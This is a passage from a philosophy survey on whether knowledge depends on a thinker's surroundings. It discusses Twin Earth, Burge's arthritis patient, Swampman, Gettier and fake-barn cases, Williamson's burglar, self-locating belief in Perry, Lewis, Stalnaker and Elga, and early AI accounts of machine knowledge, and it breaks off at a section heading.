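3. Whether something is the same liquid depends on its chemical nature, even if nobody yet knows what that is.
4. So Oscar₁'s word "water" applies only to H₂O, and Oscar₂'s applies only to XYZ.
5. When each says "Water quenches thirst", he expresses a belief. Oscar₁'s belief is true if and only if H₂O quenches thirst, and Oscar₂'s is true if and only if XYZ does.
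6. One proposition can't have two different conditions for being true, so they believe different propositions. If both beliefs amount to knowledge, they know different propositions.

Putnam at first stopped at step 4 and called it absurd to think his duplicate's psychological state differed from his own. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, Tyler Burge corrected him by arguing that the thoughts differ too, and Putnam came to agree.

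A human body contains a lot of water, so Oscar₂ could not match Oscar₁ atom for atom. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and he thought of each as a kind of tree. On a Twin Earth where the two words have switched meanings, his exact duplicate means beech when he says "elm". Putnam could still mean elm because other speakers can recognize elms. He called this the division of linguistic labour, and compared it to the way people can wear gold rings without being able to test for gold.

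According to course notes from the University of Washington, the judgement that XYZ is not water is crucial to the argument. Someone could reject it by saying that "water" applies to any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes, much as "fuel" applies to both coal and petrol. The Oscars would then believe the same thing. Putnam replied that when we explain a word by pointing at a glass, we assume that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what people call water, and we withdraw the explanation if it turns out to be gin. He was later less strict about the words themselves, writing in a 1982 comment on Jerry Fodor that whether he treats the Twin Earth word as the same as ours depends on why he is translating it. This weakens step 4, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks that Oscar's internal state settles the matter.

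In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) gives versions that depend less on the meanings of words. In one, tigers never evolved, but an unrelated species looks just like them. Our internal duplicates in that situation would say "There are tigers". If they believed that there are tigers, they would be wrong, but they are no more mistaken than we are, so they must believe something else. This still assumes that the look-alikes are not tigers. His other example needs no assumption about kinds. He looks at a wasp and thinks "This wasp is alive", while his duplicate in another possible situation looks at an exactly similar wasp and thinks the same words. Each belief is about the wasp in front of the thinker, so the two beliefs are about different wasps.

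### The patient who misunderstood a word

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge 1979) describes a case in which the only difference is in how other people talk. A man has many correct beliefs about arthritis. He knows, for instance, that he has had it for years in his wrists and ankles. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

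Burge then imagines the man living through exactly the same physical events, from birth up to his visit to the doctor. He has the same diseases, makes the same movements and hears the same words. But in this situation doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. The man happens never to have heard anything that would reveal the difference.

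In that community, the word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and he has no other word that does. It is hard to see how he could have acquired the idea of arthritis, so he doesn't believe that he has had arthritis for years, and therefore doesn't know it. When he says "I have arthritis in the thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may well be true. Burge adds that the man could have died as soon as he reported his fear, so the difference in his beliefs can't depend on what the doctor says next.

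The natural objection is that the man never had the ordinary concept. Perhaps he used "arthritis" for an idea of his own that covers thighs, and what he told the doctor was true. But he says he was wrong, rather than complaining that the doctor has misunderstood him. Besides, most people are mistaken about some of the words they use, and if every such mistake gave them a private concept, they would share far fewer beliefs than we suppose.

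Another reply, which follows Church's treatment of Mates, is that the man was mistaken about the English word "arthritis". This may be right about his thigh, but it leaves out his correct beliefs, such as that arthritis is better than liver cancer. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, holds that the argument falls far short of showing what its supporters, who come from both sides of the debate over whether content is internal, have claimed for it. The argument certainly depends on how we ordinarily report the beliefs of people who half understand a word, more so than the example of the two wasps does.

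### Swampman

Davidson describes a duplicate who differs only in his history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Nobody notices anything wrong. But Davidson says that Swampman "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". Swampman never learned the word "house" from houses, so he doesn't mean anything by it, and Davidson doesn't see how he could have any thoughts. If he has none, he knows nothing. Davidson allows that Swampman could think, despite his odd origin, once he had acquired a suitable history of dealings with the world.

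Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, reaches the same verdict but adds an evolutionary reason. Natural selection did not shape anything in Swampman's head for forming concepts or beliefs, so nothing determines whether his brain is working correctly. She infers that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so doesn't think at all. Swampman raises a similar difficulty for Stalnaker's theory that a belief carries information under normal conditions, since it isn't clear that any conditions are normal for a creature of no species.

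Millikan argues that the dispute is about more than the word "thinking". Ordinary thinkers have evolved, have learned from their surroundings and have brains wired in a certain way, while Swampman has only the wiring. A scientific kind, she says, must support inferences from some members to others, and there must be a reason why these inferences work. Humans are alike because they inherit copies of genes from a common stock, whereas Swampman is like Davidson because their molecules match. We can predict that Swampman salivates, but only because Davidson does. Nothing explains why Swampman should be like humans in general, so the science of human psychology doesn't apply to him.

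This argument shows why a psychologist might leave Swampman out, but it hardly shows that he has no thoughts. He can find his way to the house and give a visitor directions, and a reader who doesn't already accept Davidson's or Millikan's theory may well say that he knows where it is. The case therefore illustrates those theories better than it supports them. It is safer to conclude only that Swampman doesn't know what Davidson knew about himself. He seems to remember buying the house, but he has never bought anything, so even if he has thoughts about the past, many of those about his own past are false.

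### The same belief, known and not known

In the cases above, except that of Swampman's false memories, duplicates know different things because they believe different things. Duplicates can also differ in what they know when their beliefs have the same content.

Suppose surgeons removed Ann's brain last night and put it in a vat, where a computer sends it the signals it would have received from her eyes and ears. Her brain is in the same state as it would have been if she had been left alone and were now watching the rain. Either way, she believes that it is raining in her town. If the town is dry, the brain in the vat has a false belief. If it happens to be raining, the belief is true, but she still doesn't know that it is raining, because the rain has nothing to do with her believing it. The example makes the operation recent because Putnam argued that a brain that had always been in a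 vat couldn't think about ordinary things like trees.

Gettier describes such a case in his 1963 article *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* The president of a company has assured Smith that Jones will get a certain job. Smith has also counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither of these facts. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know that it is true, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket rather than his own.

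Gettier was arguing against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. His story becomes a case of duplicates when we compare it with one in which the president was right about Jones and both men have the same coins in their pockets as before. In the new story, Smith believes the same proposition for the same reasons, and it is again true. This time he knows it, if such an assurance can ever give someone knowledge about the future. The two Smiths share their internal state, their belief, its truth and its justification, but only the second has knowledge.

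Gettier's Smith relies on the false premise that Jones will get the job. Li (2021), in *Accidentally True Beliefs and the Williamsonian Mental State of Knowing*, adapts two cases from Alvin Goldman that don't involve a false premise. In both, Henry is driving through the country and naming things for his son. He has good eyesight, gets a clear view of a barn and says "That's a barn". In the first case, he is in an ordinary district and knows that it is a barn. In the second, he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By luck, he is looking at a real barn, but any of the fakes would have fooled him. The traditional verdict is that he doesn't know that it is a barn.

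Unlike the verdict on Smith, this one is disputed. Li reports that some philosophers think Henry does know, because they explain knowledge by a belief's relation to what makes it true, in this case the barn. Many people outside philosophy have also said that he knows when researchers told them such stories. It is also unclear how near the fakes must be to stop Henry from knowing. They would hardly matter if they were all on another continent, and it is hard to say why the county line should make the difference.

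Paulson (2023), in *First-Class and Coach-Class Knowledge*, tries to explain why people hesitate. Henry's main reason, the way the building looks, is a good one. But he also relies on a bad background assumption, that things that look like barns around there are barns. Paulson concludes that Henry has a lower grade of knowledge, called coach-class. This fits the mixed reactions, but it requires us to accept that knowledge comes in grades.

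Even if Henry knows, the vat and coin cases show that duplicates with the same belief can differ in knowledge. Lincoln's death also shows that a distant event can take away someone's knowledge by making his belief false. The barn case matters for the narrower claim that things with no effect on a thinker can take away her knowledge while leaving her belief true.

| Case | What is the same | What differs | What each thinker knows |
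|---|---|---|---|
| Elms and beeches | Thinker | What people call "elm" | One can know things about elms, the other about beeches |
| Burge's patient | Thinker, his physical history, what he has heard | What other people mean by "arthritis" | Only the actual patient knows that he has had arthritis for years |
| Swampman | Thinker's present state and surroundings | History | According to Davidson, Swampman knows nothing |
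| Brain in a vat | Brain, belief | Source of the signals | Only the Ann who is watching the rain knows that it is raining |
| Smith | Thinker, belief, its truth and justification | Who gets the job | Smith knows only if Jones gets it |
| Henry | Thinker, belief, the barn he sees | Other buildings nearby | In fake-barn country, disputed |
| Contextualism | The knower and her world | The speaker's standards | "Ann knows" is true when one speaker says it and false when another does |

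### Narrow content

Some philosophers accept the verdicts on Twin Earth but hold that the Oscars still share a kind of content, which they call narrow content. Fodor suggested in *Psychosemantics* that this content is a rule that takes a thinker's surroundings and gives the proposition he believes in them. If *n* is the narrow content of the belief that both Oscars express with "Water quenches thirst", then:

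*n*(Earth) = the proposition that H₂O quenches thirst

*n*(Twin Earth) = the proposition that XYZ quenches thirst

One motive for narrow content is to explain action. Both Oscars reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and their brains move their arms in the same way, so it seems that psychology should explain both movements by the same belief. Another motive is to account for self-knowledge. Oscar₁ can normally say what he believes without doing any chemistry. But if what he believes depends on chemical facts he doesn't know, it may seem that he can't tell whether his belief is about H₂O or XYZ.

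Williamson answers that we usually want to explain actions described by their relation to the world. Napoleon invaded Russia because he believed that Russia was militarily vulnerable, and a rule that picks out different countries in different surroundings might explain the invasion less well. On self-knowledge, Williamson points out that a person's thought about his own belief reuses the content of that belief. When Oscar₁ thinks "I believe that water quenches thirst", the word "water" applies to H₂O there too, so he gets his own belief right without comparing it with Oscar₂'s. Davidson argues that a belief can be a state of the body even though we identify it partly by its outside causes. Sunburn is a state of the skin, but skin in the same condition isn't sunburnt unless the sun caused that condition.

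Williamson's main objection is that nobody has explained when two people who are not duplicates share a narrow content. Ann's brain is never in exactly the same state as Bob's, or even as her own five minutes earlier. Fodor's rule suggests that two states could have the same narrow content if they would have the same ordinary content in all the same surroundings. But to apply this test, we would already need to know what gives a state its ordinary content in any surroundings. If Davidson is right about Swampman, the surroundings would also have to include the thinker's history.

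A more basic problem is that whatever someone knows is true, but Fodor's narrow content isn't true or false until we supply some surroundings, so it can't be what Oscar₁ knows. An examiner who studied only his body could at best discover that he believes one thing if he lives on Earth and another if he lives on Twin Earth, and would have to find out where he lives to learn which he believes. Others take narrow content to be a claim about the drinkable liquid around here, which is true or false only relative to where the thinker is.

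### Belief inside, truth outside

The traditional way to explain cases like Smith's is to divide knowing into an inner part and an outer part. Smith's mind is the same whoever gets the job, and the rest is a matter of luck. As a formula:

K(*a*, *p*) if and only if B(*a*, *p*), *p* is true, and X

Here X stands for whatever else knowledge requires. On this view, we could examine Ann and learn that she believes the bridge is closed, and perhaps what her reasons are. To learn whether she knows it, we would also have to examine the bridge and how it is connected to her belief.

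Since Gettier, philosophers have proposed many conditions to add to true belief to get knowledge, and counterexamples have followed. Williamson suspects that the search rests on a fallacy. Being coloured is necessary for being red, but no independent property added to being coloured makes a thing red. Similarly, knowledge may require truth and belief without being true belief plus some independent condition.

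Twin Earth is a problem for the inner half of the division too, because if what Ann believes depends on her surroundings, her believing it is not purely inner either. If a defender counted the content of her belief as another outer condition, the inner part would be only a state of her brain, and someone who examined only that state couldn't tell that it was about a bridge.

### Williamson's burglar

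Williamson rejects the division. He holds that knowing is itself a state of mind, so for each proposition *p* there is a mental state that a person is in if and only if she knows *p*. He denies that believing truly is a mental state, since it combines a mental state with something outside the mind. He admits that this may seem odd, because believing truly comes between knowing and believing, which are both mental states, but he compares it to a case in geometry. Being a triangle whose sides look equal to the naked eye comes between being an equilateral triangle and being a triangle, yet it isn't a geometrical property, because it depends on human eyesight.

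He thinks people already accept that what we think can depend on the world, and that they have no good reason to deny that our attitude to what we think can depend on it too. He grants that neither claim entails the other.

Williamson can also use his view to answer a familiar argument for scepticism. The sceptic says that Ann could be in exactly the same mental state if she were a brain in a vat. She wouldn't know that it was raining in that case, so the sceptic infers that she doesn't know it now. Williamson agrees that the same mental state would bring the same knowledge, but replies that the sceptic has shown only that the brain couldn't tell the difference, not that its mental state is the same. Someone may be in a mental state without being able to tell, as when his disappointment at the result of a match reveals a hope he didn't know he had.

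Williamson's main positive reason is that knowing can explain actions better than believing does. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although he risks being caught by staying so long. Williamson explains this by saying that when the burglar entered, he knew there was a diamond inside. Saying that he truly believed it would be a worse explanation. He might have believed it only because someone told him that the diamond was under the bed, when it was in a drawer. He would then probably have given up his true belief after looking under the bed. Knowledge doesn't depend on a falsehood in this way, so a burglar who knows is more likely to keep searching than one who merely has a true belief.

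*Reply to Holmen on Williamson* (2009) objects by imagining a physical double of the burglar. The double is as convinced as the original and acts the same way, but a wildly improbable quantum event has made his belief false. This shows that the knowledge isn't needed once we hold everything inside the burglar fixed. Williamson can reply that an explanation should also apply to other burglars, and that a full description of one man's brain doesn't show what persistent burglars have in common.

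But we can explain the search more simply without mentioning knowledge. We could say that the burglar was confident for several independent reasons, or that he believed all night that the diamond was there. Williamson wanted to explain the search by how things stood when the burglar entered, and the second explanation relies on what happened later. The first meets this requirement and seems to explain the search about as well as knowledge does.

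Steglich-Petersen (2010), in *Williamson on Knowledge, Action, and Causation*, accepts that knowledge is sometimes essential to a good explanation but denies that this makes it a cause. For example, we might explain why a bridge cracked by saying that a lorry was over the legal weight limit, although the legal limit played no part in causing the crack. According to *Gettier cases revisited*, people may explain actions by knowledge so often partly because knowledge is easier to think about than belief. If so, the habit is weak evidence that knowledge itself causes actions.

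Li finds a different difficulty in the barn cases. Williamson accepts the traditional verdict, so he must say that Henry is in one type of mental state in the ordinary district and another in fake-barn country. The difference can't be explained as in Twin Earth, since Henry's belief has the same content in both places. The obvious difference is that his belief could easily have been false in fake-barn country but not in the ordinary district. This looks like a fact about the district rather than about his mind, and Li suggests that Williamson may need a view on which the mind extends into the surroundings.

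If Williamson is right, a complete examination of someone's brain would not reveal all of her mental states, because it would not reveal what she knows. Scans of the citizen's brain just before and just after Lincoln's death could show no relevant difference, although on Williamson's view his mental state has changed. The citizen couldn't detect the change by introspection either, since he would still think he knew who the President was.

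## Knowing every proposition without knowing who you are

Someone who wonders whether a bridge is closed is unsure what the world is like. A person can also be unsure who she is, where she is or what time it is. Philosophers call beliefs about these matters self-locating. Self-locating beliefs are a problem for the relational analysis because two people may know all the same propositions about the world they share, and yet only one of them may know where she is.

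### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry tells how he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Finally Perry realized that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his cart.

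Perry would report his new belief by saying "I am making a mess". "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it and when, so another shopper could have said the same words and been wrong. To find a proposition that Perry came to believe, we have to replace "I" with something else. "The shopper with the torn sack is making a mess" isn't a new belief, because he believed that all along. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. Likewise, a description such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" explains it only if he believed that he fit the description. He might also have been wrong about the description. If he had shaved and forgotten, the proposition would be false, although he was making a mess.

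Russellian propositions, which can contain Perry himself, don't help either. Suppose he sees himself in a mirror at the end of the aisle, mistakes the reflection for another man, and thinks "He is making a mess". He now believes the Russellian proposition that John Perry is making a mess, but he speeds up instead of stopping.

The word "now" creates the same difficulty. A professor knows all morning that the department meeting starts at noon. At noon he leaves his office because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now.

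Frege seems to have accepted propositions about a person that only that person can grasp. On this view, the shopper would have learned a proposition that nobody else could express. Perry has no decisive argument against such propositions, but he sees no need for them. They also cannot be shared, although propositions were supposed to be sharable.

### Two gods

The shopper doesn't know everything about his world, so one might hope to blame his mistake on some ordinary proposition that he has missed. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, rules this out by imagining two gods who know exactly which possible world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, perhaps because each sees every part of the world equally well and can't tell where he is looking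 from. The argument runs:

1. Each god knows every proposition that is true in their world.
2. Neither god knows whether he lives on the tallest mountain or the coldest.
3. If one of them found out, he would know something he doesn't know now.
4. He would not know any new proposition, because by step 1 there are none left to learn.
5. So some knowledge is not knowledge of a proposition.

Lewis takes propositions to be sets of possible worlds, but the argument also covers Russellian structured propositions. These too are true or false of a whole world, so they can't be true for one inhabitant and false for another.

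One objection is that step 1 conflicts with step 2. Suppose there is a second world exactly like the first, except that the gods have changed places. A god who doesn't know which mountain he lives on would then not know which of these worlds he is in. Lewis replies that the god could know he is in the first world and still not know which of its two mountains he lives on. If he is on the tallest mountain, he knows the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain". But he doesn't know that his words express this proposition, because he doesn't know who is speaking.

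### Centred worlds

Quine raised a similar problem about a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. Some possible worlds contain two such cats, one safe on a roof and one in a dog's jaws. Whether the running cat wants to be in such a world depends on which of the two it would be. Quine suggested marking a point in each world, and philosophers now usually mark a person and a time. The result is a centred world, a triple ⟨*w*, *t*, *i*⟩ of a possible world, a time and an individual. It represents a complete situation that someone could be in.

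Suppose Ann and Mary wake up in a hospital room with bandaged eyes and no memory of who they are. A nurse announces that Ann is in the left bed and Mary is in the right one. Neither patient knows which bed she is in, or whether the bridge outside is closed. If we ignore everything else, including the time, there are two possible worlds with two people in each, and so four centred worlds:

| | Centred on the patient on the left | Centred on the patient on the right |
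|---|---|---|
| Bridge closed | closed-left | closed-right |
| Bridge open | open-left | open-right |

Ann reaches out and feels a wall that only the patient in the left bed could touch. She now knows "I am the one on the left", which rules out closed-right and open-right. Both possible worlds remain, because she has learned nothing about the bridge and already knew who was in which bed. If she had instead heard on the radio that the bridge was closed, she would have ruled out one world but still not known which bed was hers.

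Four centred worlds form 2⁴ = 16 sets. Only four of these correspond to ordinary propositions, because an ordinary proposition includes both centres of a world or neither. At first Ann knows only the set of all four centred worlds. After she feels the wall, only closed-left and open-left remain possible, and she knows each of the 2² = 4 sets that contain both. The three sets that are new to her don't correspond to ordinary propositions.

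Hintikka's definition still works if we replace possible worlds with centred worlds. Knowing is still factive, if this means that what Ann knows must be true of her, in her world, at the time she knows it. What each god knows is compatible with only one possible world, but with two centres in that world.

### Lewis on ascribing properties to oneself

A set of centred worlds amounts to a property, the one the marked individuals share. For instance, the set containing closed-left and open-left corresponds to the property of being in the left bed. Lewis concludes that the objects of belief and knowledge are properties that a person ascribes to herself. Turner (2009) reports in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* that Roderick Chisholm developed the same view.

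Knowing a proposition becomes a special case of ascribing a property to oneself. For every proposition there is the property of living in a world where it is true, so when Ann learns that the bridge is closed, she ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it is closed. Everyone in her world has this property if anyone does, which is why learning that she has it doesn't help her find her bed. Different propositions correspond to different properties, so replacing propositions with these properties loses no information.

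Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who thinks he is David Hume, gives Lewis another reason to prefer properties. Hume also believed he was Hume, so the two men seem to believe the same thing, but Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. No proposition could be true for one and false for the other, since they inhabit the same world. But both can ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, which Hume had and Heimson lacks. Lewis adds that Heimson's head may match Hume's in every way that matters to what he believes, and Lewis thinks we assign objects to beliefs mainly to describe states of the head. The properties people ascribe to themselves can therefore serve as narrow content, which physical duplicates share even in cases like Twin Earth.

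Lewis also argues from the way people choose. Rudolf Lingens, another of Perry's characters, is an amnesiac lost in a library. He has worked out that he is one of two such men. One is in the Stanford library and has to go downstairs to get out, while the other is in the Widener library and has to go up. In some possible worlds both men go down. That would be good for Lingens if he is the man at Stanford and bad if he is the man at Widener, so he can't decide what to do by ranking worlds as wholes. Stalnaker had defended coarse-grained propositions by arguing that the objects of belief should distinguish the possibilities that matter to a person's choices. Lewis uses this argument against him, because two of the possibilities that matter to Lingens lie within one world.

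### Perry on what we believe and how we believe it

Perry keeps propositions but distinguishes what a person believes from the belief state in virtue of which he believes it. All the shoppers who think "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, and it leads each of them to look in his own cart. But each believes a different proposition, one about himself. A belief state therefore acts as a rule that takes a thinker and a time and gives a proposition:

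"I am making a mess", thought by Perry → the proposition that Perry is making a mess

"I am making a mess", thought by Ann → the proposition that Ann is making a mess

In the mirror version of the story, the shopper already believes the first of these propositions. By the time he stops, he believes it through a new state. People also have to change their states to keep the same belief as time passes. The professor continues to believe of noon that the meeting starts then by thinking "It will begin" before noon, "It is beginning" at noon and "It has begun" afterward. The first thought leads him to prepare, the second to leave his office and the third to apologize.

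On this view, step 5 of the argument about the gods doesn't follow. A god who found out where he lived would gain knowledge by coming to know an old proposition in a new way. This view keeps the relational analysis, but it implies that a complete list of the propositions someone knows would not fully describe her knowledge.

Lewis thinks Perry's account works as well as his own but is needlessly complicated. It uses both a proposition and a rule to describe a belief that Lewis describes with a single property.

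### Stalnaker's reply

Stalnaker uses centred worlds to describe a person's state of belief, but he holds that what she believes is always an ordinary proposition. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* states the rule that makes this possible. If two centred worlds compatible with what someone believes contain the same possible world, they also have the same centre. Anyone who is unsure who she is must therefore be unsure which world she is in, so Lewis's gods are impossible.

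In the hospital room case, Stalnaker would replace the two centres in one world with two worlds. In one, the person now reaching for the wall is in the left bed, and in the other, that same person is in the right bed, so Ann rules out worlds when she feels the wall. Lingens can likewise know what he expresses by "I am hungry" without knowing that Lingens is hungry. In one world compatible with what he knows, he is Lingens. In another, he is a different hungry amnesiac, and Lingens is not hungry.

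Stalnaker has to accept worlds that differ only in who is who, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reports that he concedes this. He must also answer Lewis's point that a god could know which of two such worlds was his and still wonder which mountain he lived on. It is hard to see how the god could know which world was his unless someone told him which god he was. Even if he read a book that named the gods and said where each lived, Stalnaker can reply that he wouldn't fully know which world it described unless he knew which name was his own. This resembles Stalnaker's claim that people who seem ignorant of mathematics don't know what certain sentences express, and readers who doubted that claim may doubt this one.

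Adding names to Stalnaker's models causes a further problem. Stalnaker holds that people who know something know that they know it. But if a name simply refers to its bearer, "Lingens knows that Lingens is hungry" can be true in a model while "Lingens knows that Lingens knows that Lingens is hungry" is false. According to *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*, he can keep the principle by treating names as descriptions, but that has other difficulties.

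### Is this only Frege's puzzle again?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (*The Inessential Indexical*, 2013) and Ofra Magidor (2015) deny that the first person raises a new problem. Cappelen and Dever retell Perry's story without the first person. A shopper is looking for Clark Kent, who is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman. When he realizes that Superman is Clark Kent, he tells Superman to clean up. His new belief explains his new behaviour, just as in Perry's version. The sceptics argue that whatever solves Frege's puzzle should also deal with Perry's shopper.

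The comparison is partly fair, because the shopper in front of the mirror thinks of one man in two ways. Salmon could say that the shopper already believed that Perry was making a mess and later came to believe it under a new guise. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this guise is neither a description nor a way of pointing someone out, so first-person beliefs would still form a category of their own. The comparison also does less to explain what people who think "I am making a mess" have in common. Each of them checks his own cart, though no two of them believe the same proposition.

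Cappelen and Dever's second argument concerns action. Suppose Mike's trousers catch fire while his friend Andy watches. Both believe that Mike's trousers are on fire, and both want Mike to drop and roll, but only Mike rolls. Defenders of self-locating belief say that only Mike believes that he himself is on fire. Cappelen and Dever say that the men differ in ability, since Mike can make Mike roll and Andy can't. They also imagine a god who shuts a door merely by thinking "The door is closed", without thinking about himself.

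This explains the difference between Mike and Andy, but not the change in the shopper's behaviour. He could have straightened his sack at any time, and he believed of the man in the mirror, who was himself, that the man was making a mess. Yet he did nothing about his own cart until he realized who that man was. To explain the delay, the sceptics have to return to their first argument. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still holds that there are essential indexicals, in the sense he originally meant.

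### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Putnam's Oscars live on different planets and have never heard of each other, but Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, considers a man who learns that he has a duplicate in his own world. Dr Evil is in a base on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. The Force says it has built a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr Evil's, and he is reading the same message. The Force will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr Evil knows that the Force never misleads anyone.

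Before the message arrived, Dr Evil knew who he was. Elga argues that he should now be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr Evil, and so should surrender if his plans aren't worth the risk of torture. Both men seem to remember growing up as Dr Evil, and whoever reads the message knows that one of them is wrong. If Elga is right, Dr Evil no longer knows that he is Dr Evil, though he still is. He can still know everything he used to know about where Dr Evil is and what Dr Evil has done.

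Elga's principle is that two centred worlds deserve equal confidence if they contain the same possible world and their marked individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states. The principle doesn't require Ann to take seriously the idea that she is a brain in a vat, because the world where she is one is a different possible world.

He supports the principle with a case involving a biased coin. While Al is asleep, researchers toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. They duplicate Al however it lands, and both men wake in indistinguishable states. According to Elga, Al's degrees of belief on waking should satisfy three conditions:

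1. P(heads) = 0.1.
2. P(heads, given that I am Al) = 0.1, because the coin had no effect on the duplication.
3. P(heads, given that either it landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate) = 0.1.

By conditions 2 and 3, "tails and I am Al" must be as probable as "tails and I am the duplicate". Together they have probability 0.9, so each has 0.45. Condition 2 then gives "heads and I am Al" a probability of 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and I am the duplicate". Al therefore assigns a probability of 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 to being Al.

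The argument depends on condition 3, which Elga defends with a version of the case in which the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wake if it lands tails. He thinks whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin. But if Al had good reason to trust his memory of being Al, waking up would be evidence of heads. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) object that the argument is circular, because it uses a claim that is justified only if we already accept the principle. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that such principles confuse uncertainty with risk, since Dr Evil could be unsure who he is without having any reason to set the odds at exactly one half.

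Suppose Dr Evil and Dup each think "I am Dr Evil" just before the message arrives. Lewis would say they ascribe the same property to themselves, which only Dr Evil has. For Perry, they are in the same belief state, but Dr Evil believes a true proposition about himself and Dup a false one. On Stalnaker's view, someone who reads the message and is unsure which man he is must be unsure which possible world he is in. Elga's principle, as he states it, then does not apply to the case, because it compares only centres within a single world.

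### Sharing and disagreement

If the objects of knowledge are properties, the inference about Ann and Bob gives a strange result. Ann, in hospital, knows that she is in the left bed, so she stands in the knowing relation to the property of being in the left bed. If Bob believes everything Ann knows, he ascribes that property to himself, so he believes that he is in the left bed even though he is at home in his kitchen. The inference is still valid, but its second premise no longer means what anyone would use it to mean.

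Treating these beliefs as self-ascriptions of properties also gives the wrong account of disagreement. If Ann and Mary each think "I am in the left bed", they ascribe the same property to themselves, but they can't both be right. If Mary instead thinks "I am not in the left bed", they ascribe opposite properties to themselves without disagreeing.

It is also hard to say what people communicate when they express self-locating beliefs. When Ann tells the nurse "I am in the left bed", she doesn't want the nurse to believe that she, the nurse, is in the left bed. On one proposal, the nurse ascribes a different property to herself, that of talking to someone in the left bed. On another, Ann communicates an ordinary proposition, such as that Ann is in the left bed, and each of them works out what it means for her. This requires a suitable ordinary proposition whenever people talk about themselves,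 and critics doubt that there always is one. On a third proposal, people can pass on a self-locating belief unchanged when it applies to both of them, as "It's getting hot in here" usually does, but "I am in the left bed" then needs a different explanation.

A person has a similar problem in keeping her own beliefs over time. At half past eleven the professor is certain that it is not yet noon. Half an hour later he has to give up this belief, although he was never wrong. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for revising degrees of belief, a certainty can never become less than certain, so the rule has to be changed or supplemented.

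Lewis can still describe agreement between people. Suppose Heimson convinces his psychiatrist that he is Hume. The psychiatrist then ascribes to himself the property of treating a patient who is Hume. Since Heimson is that patient, they agree about Heimson. Their agreement depends on how they are related and doesn't require a single thing that they both believe.

Perry can say that there is such a thing, namely the proposition that Heimson is Hume. On his account, Ann and the nurse both know the proposition that Ann is in the left bed, and "Bob believes everything Ann knows" keeps its ordinary meaning. But Ann already knew that proposition once the nurse had announced who was in which bed, before Ann reached out and felt the wall.

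## What a machine knows, given its state and its surroundings

A thermostat's state can correlate with the temperature of a room even though the thermostat stores no sentence about the room. Whether such a device knows that the room is warm was a practical question for people who built early robots and planning programs, and they disagreed about it much as philosophers had disagreed about sentences and propositions. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) describes the two sides. On the view then standard in artificial intelligence, a machine knows a fact if its state contains a sentence of a formal language that expresses the fact, or contains other sentences from which that sentence follows by rules of logic. On the other view, what a machine knows depends on how its states are related over time to the states of its environment.

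### Sentences in memory

Konolige wanted to build a computer agent that could carry out cooperative tasks (*A First-Order Formalization of Knowledge and Action for a Multiagent Planning System*, 1980). Such an agent has to plan around what others know, so its designer needs a theory of what it is to know something. At about the same time, Robert Moore and Gary Hendrix proposed that to believe something is to have a sentence of an internal language stored in the right way, which is close to Fodor's view of human belief.

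Konolige later developed this idea into his deduction model. An agent has a list of basic sentences and a set of rules, and it believes whatever it can derive from the sentences by the rules. Suppose a program stores "The boiler is on" and "If the boiler is on, the house is warm". It believes that the house is warm only if its rules allow it to combine the two, even though the conclusion follows from them. Since the designer can give an agent as few rules as she likes, it need not believe every consequence of its beliefs. An account of knowledge would also have to require at least that the sentences are true.

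A word in a computer's memory isn't about warmth just because it is spelled W-A-R-M. If an engineer connected a light meter to the part of the program that writes the word, the program would store "The house is warm" whenever the sun came out. We could say that the program has a false belief about warmth, or that its word "warm" means sunny. To choose between these, we need a theory of what gives a stored sentence its content.

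### Knowledge without stored sentences

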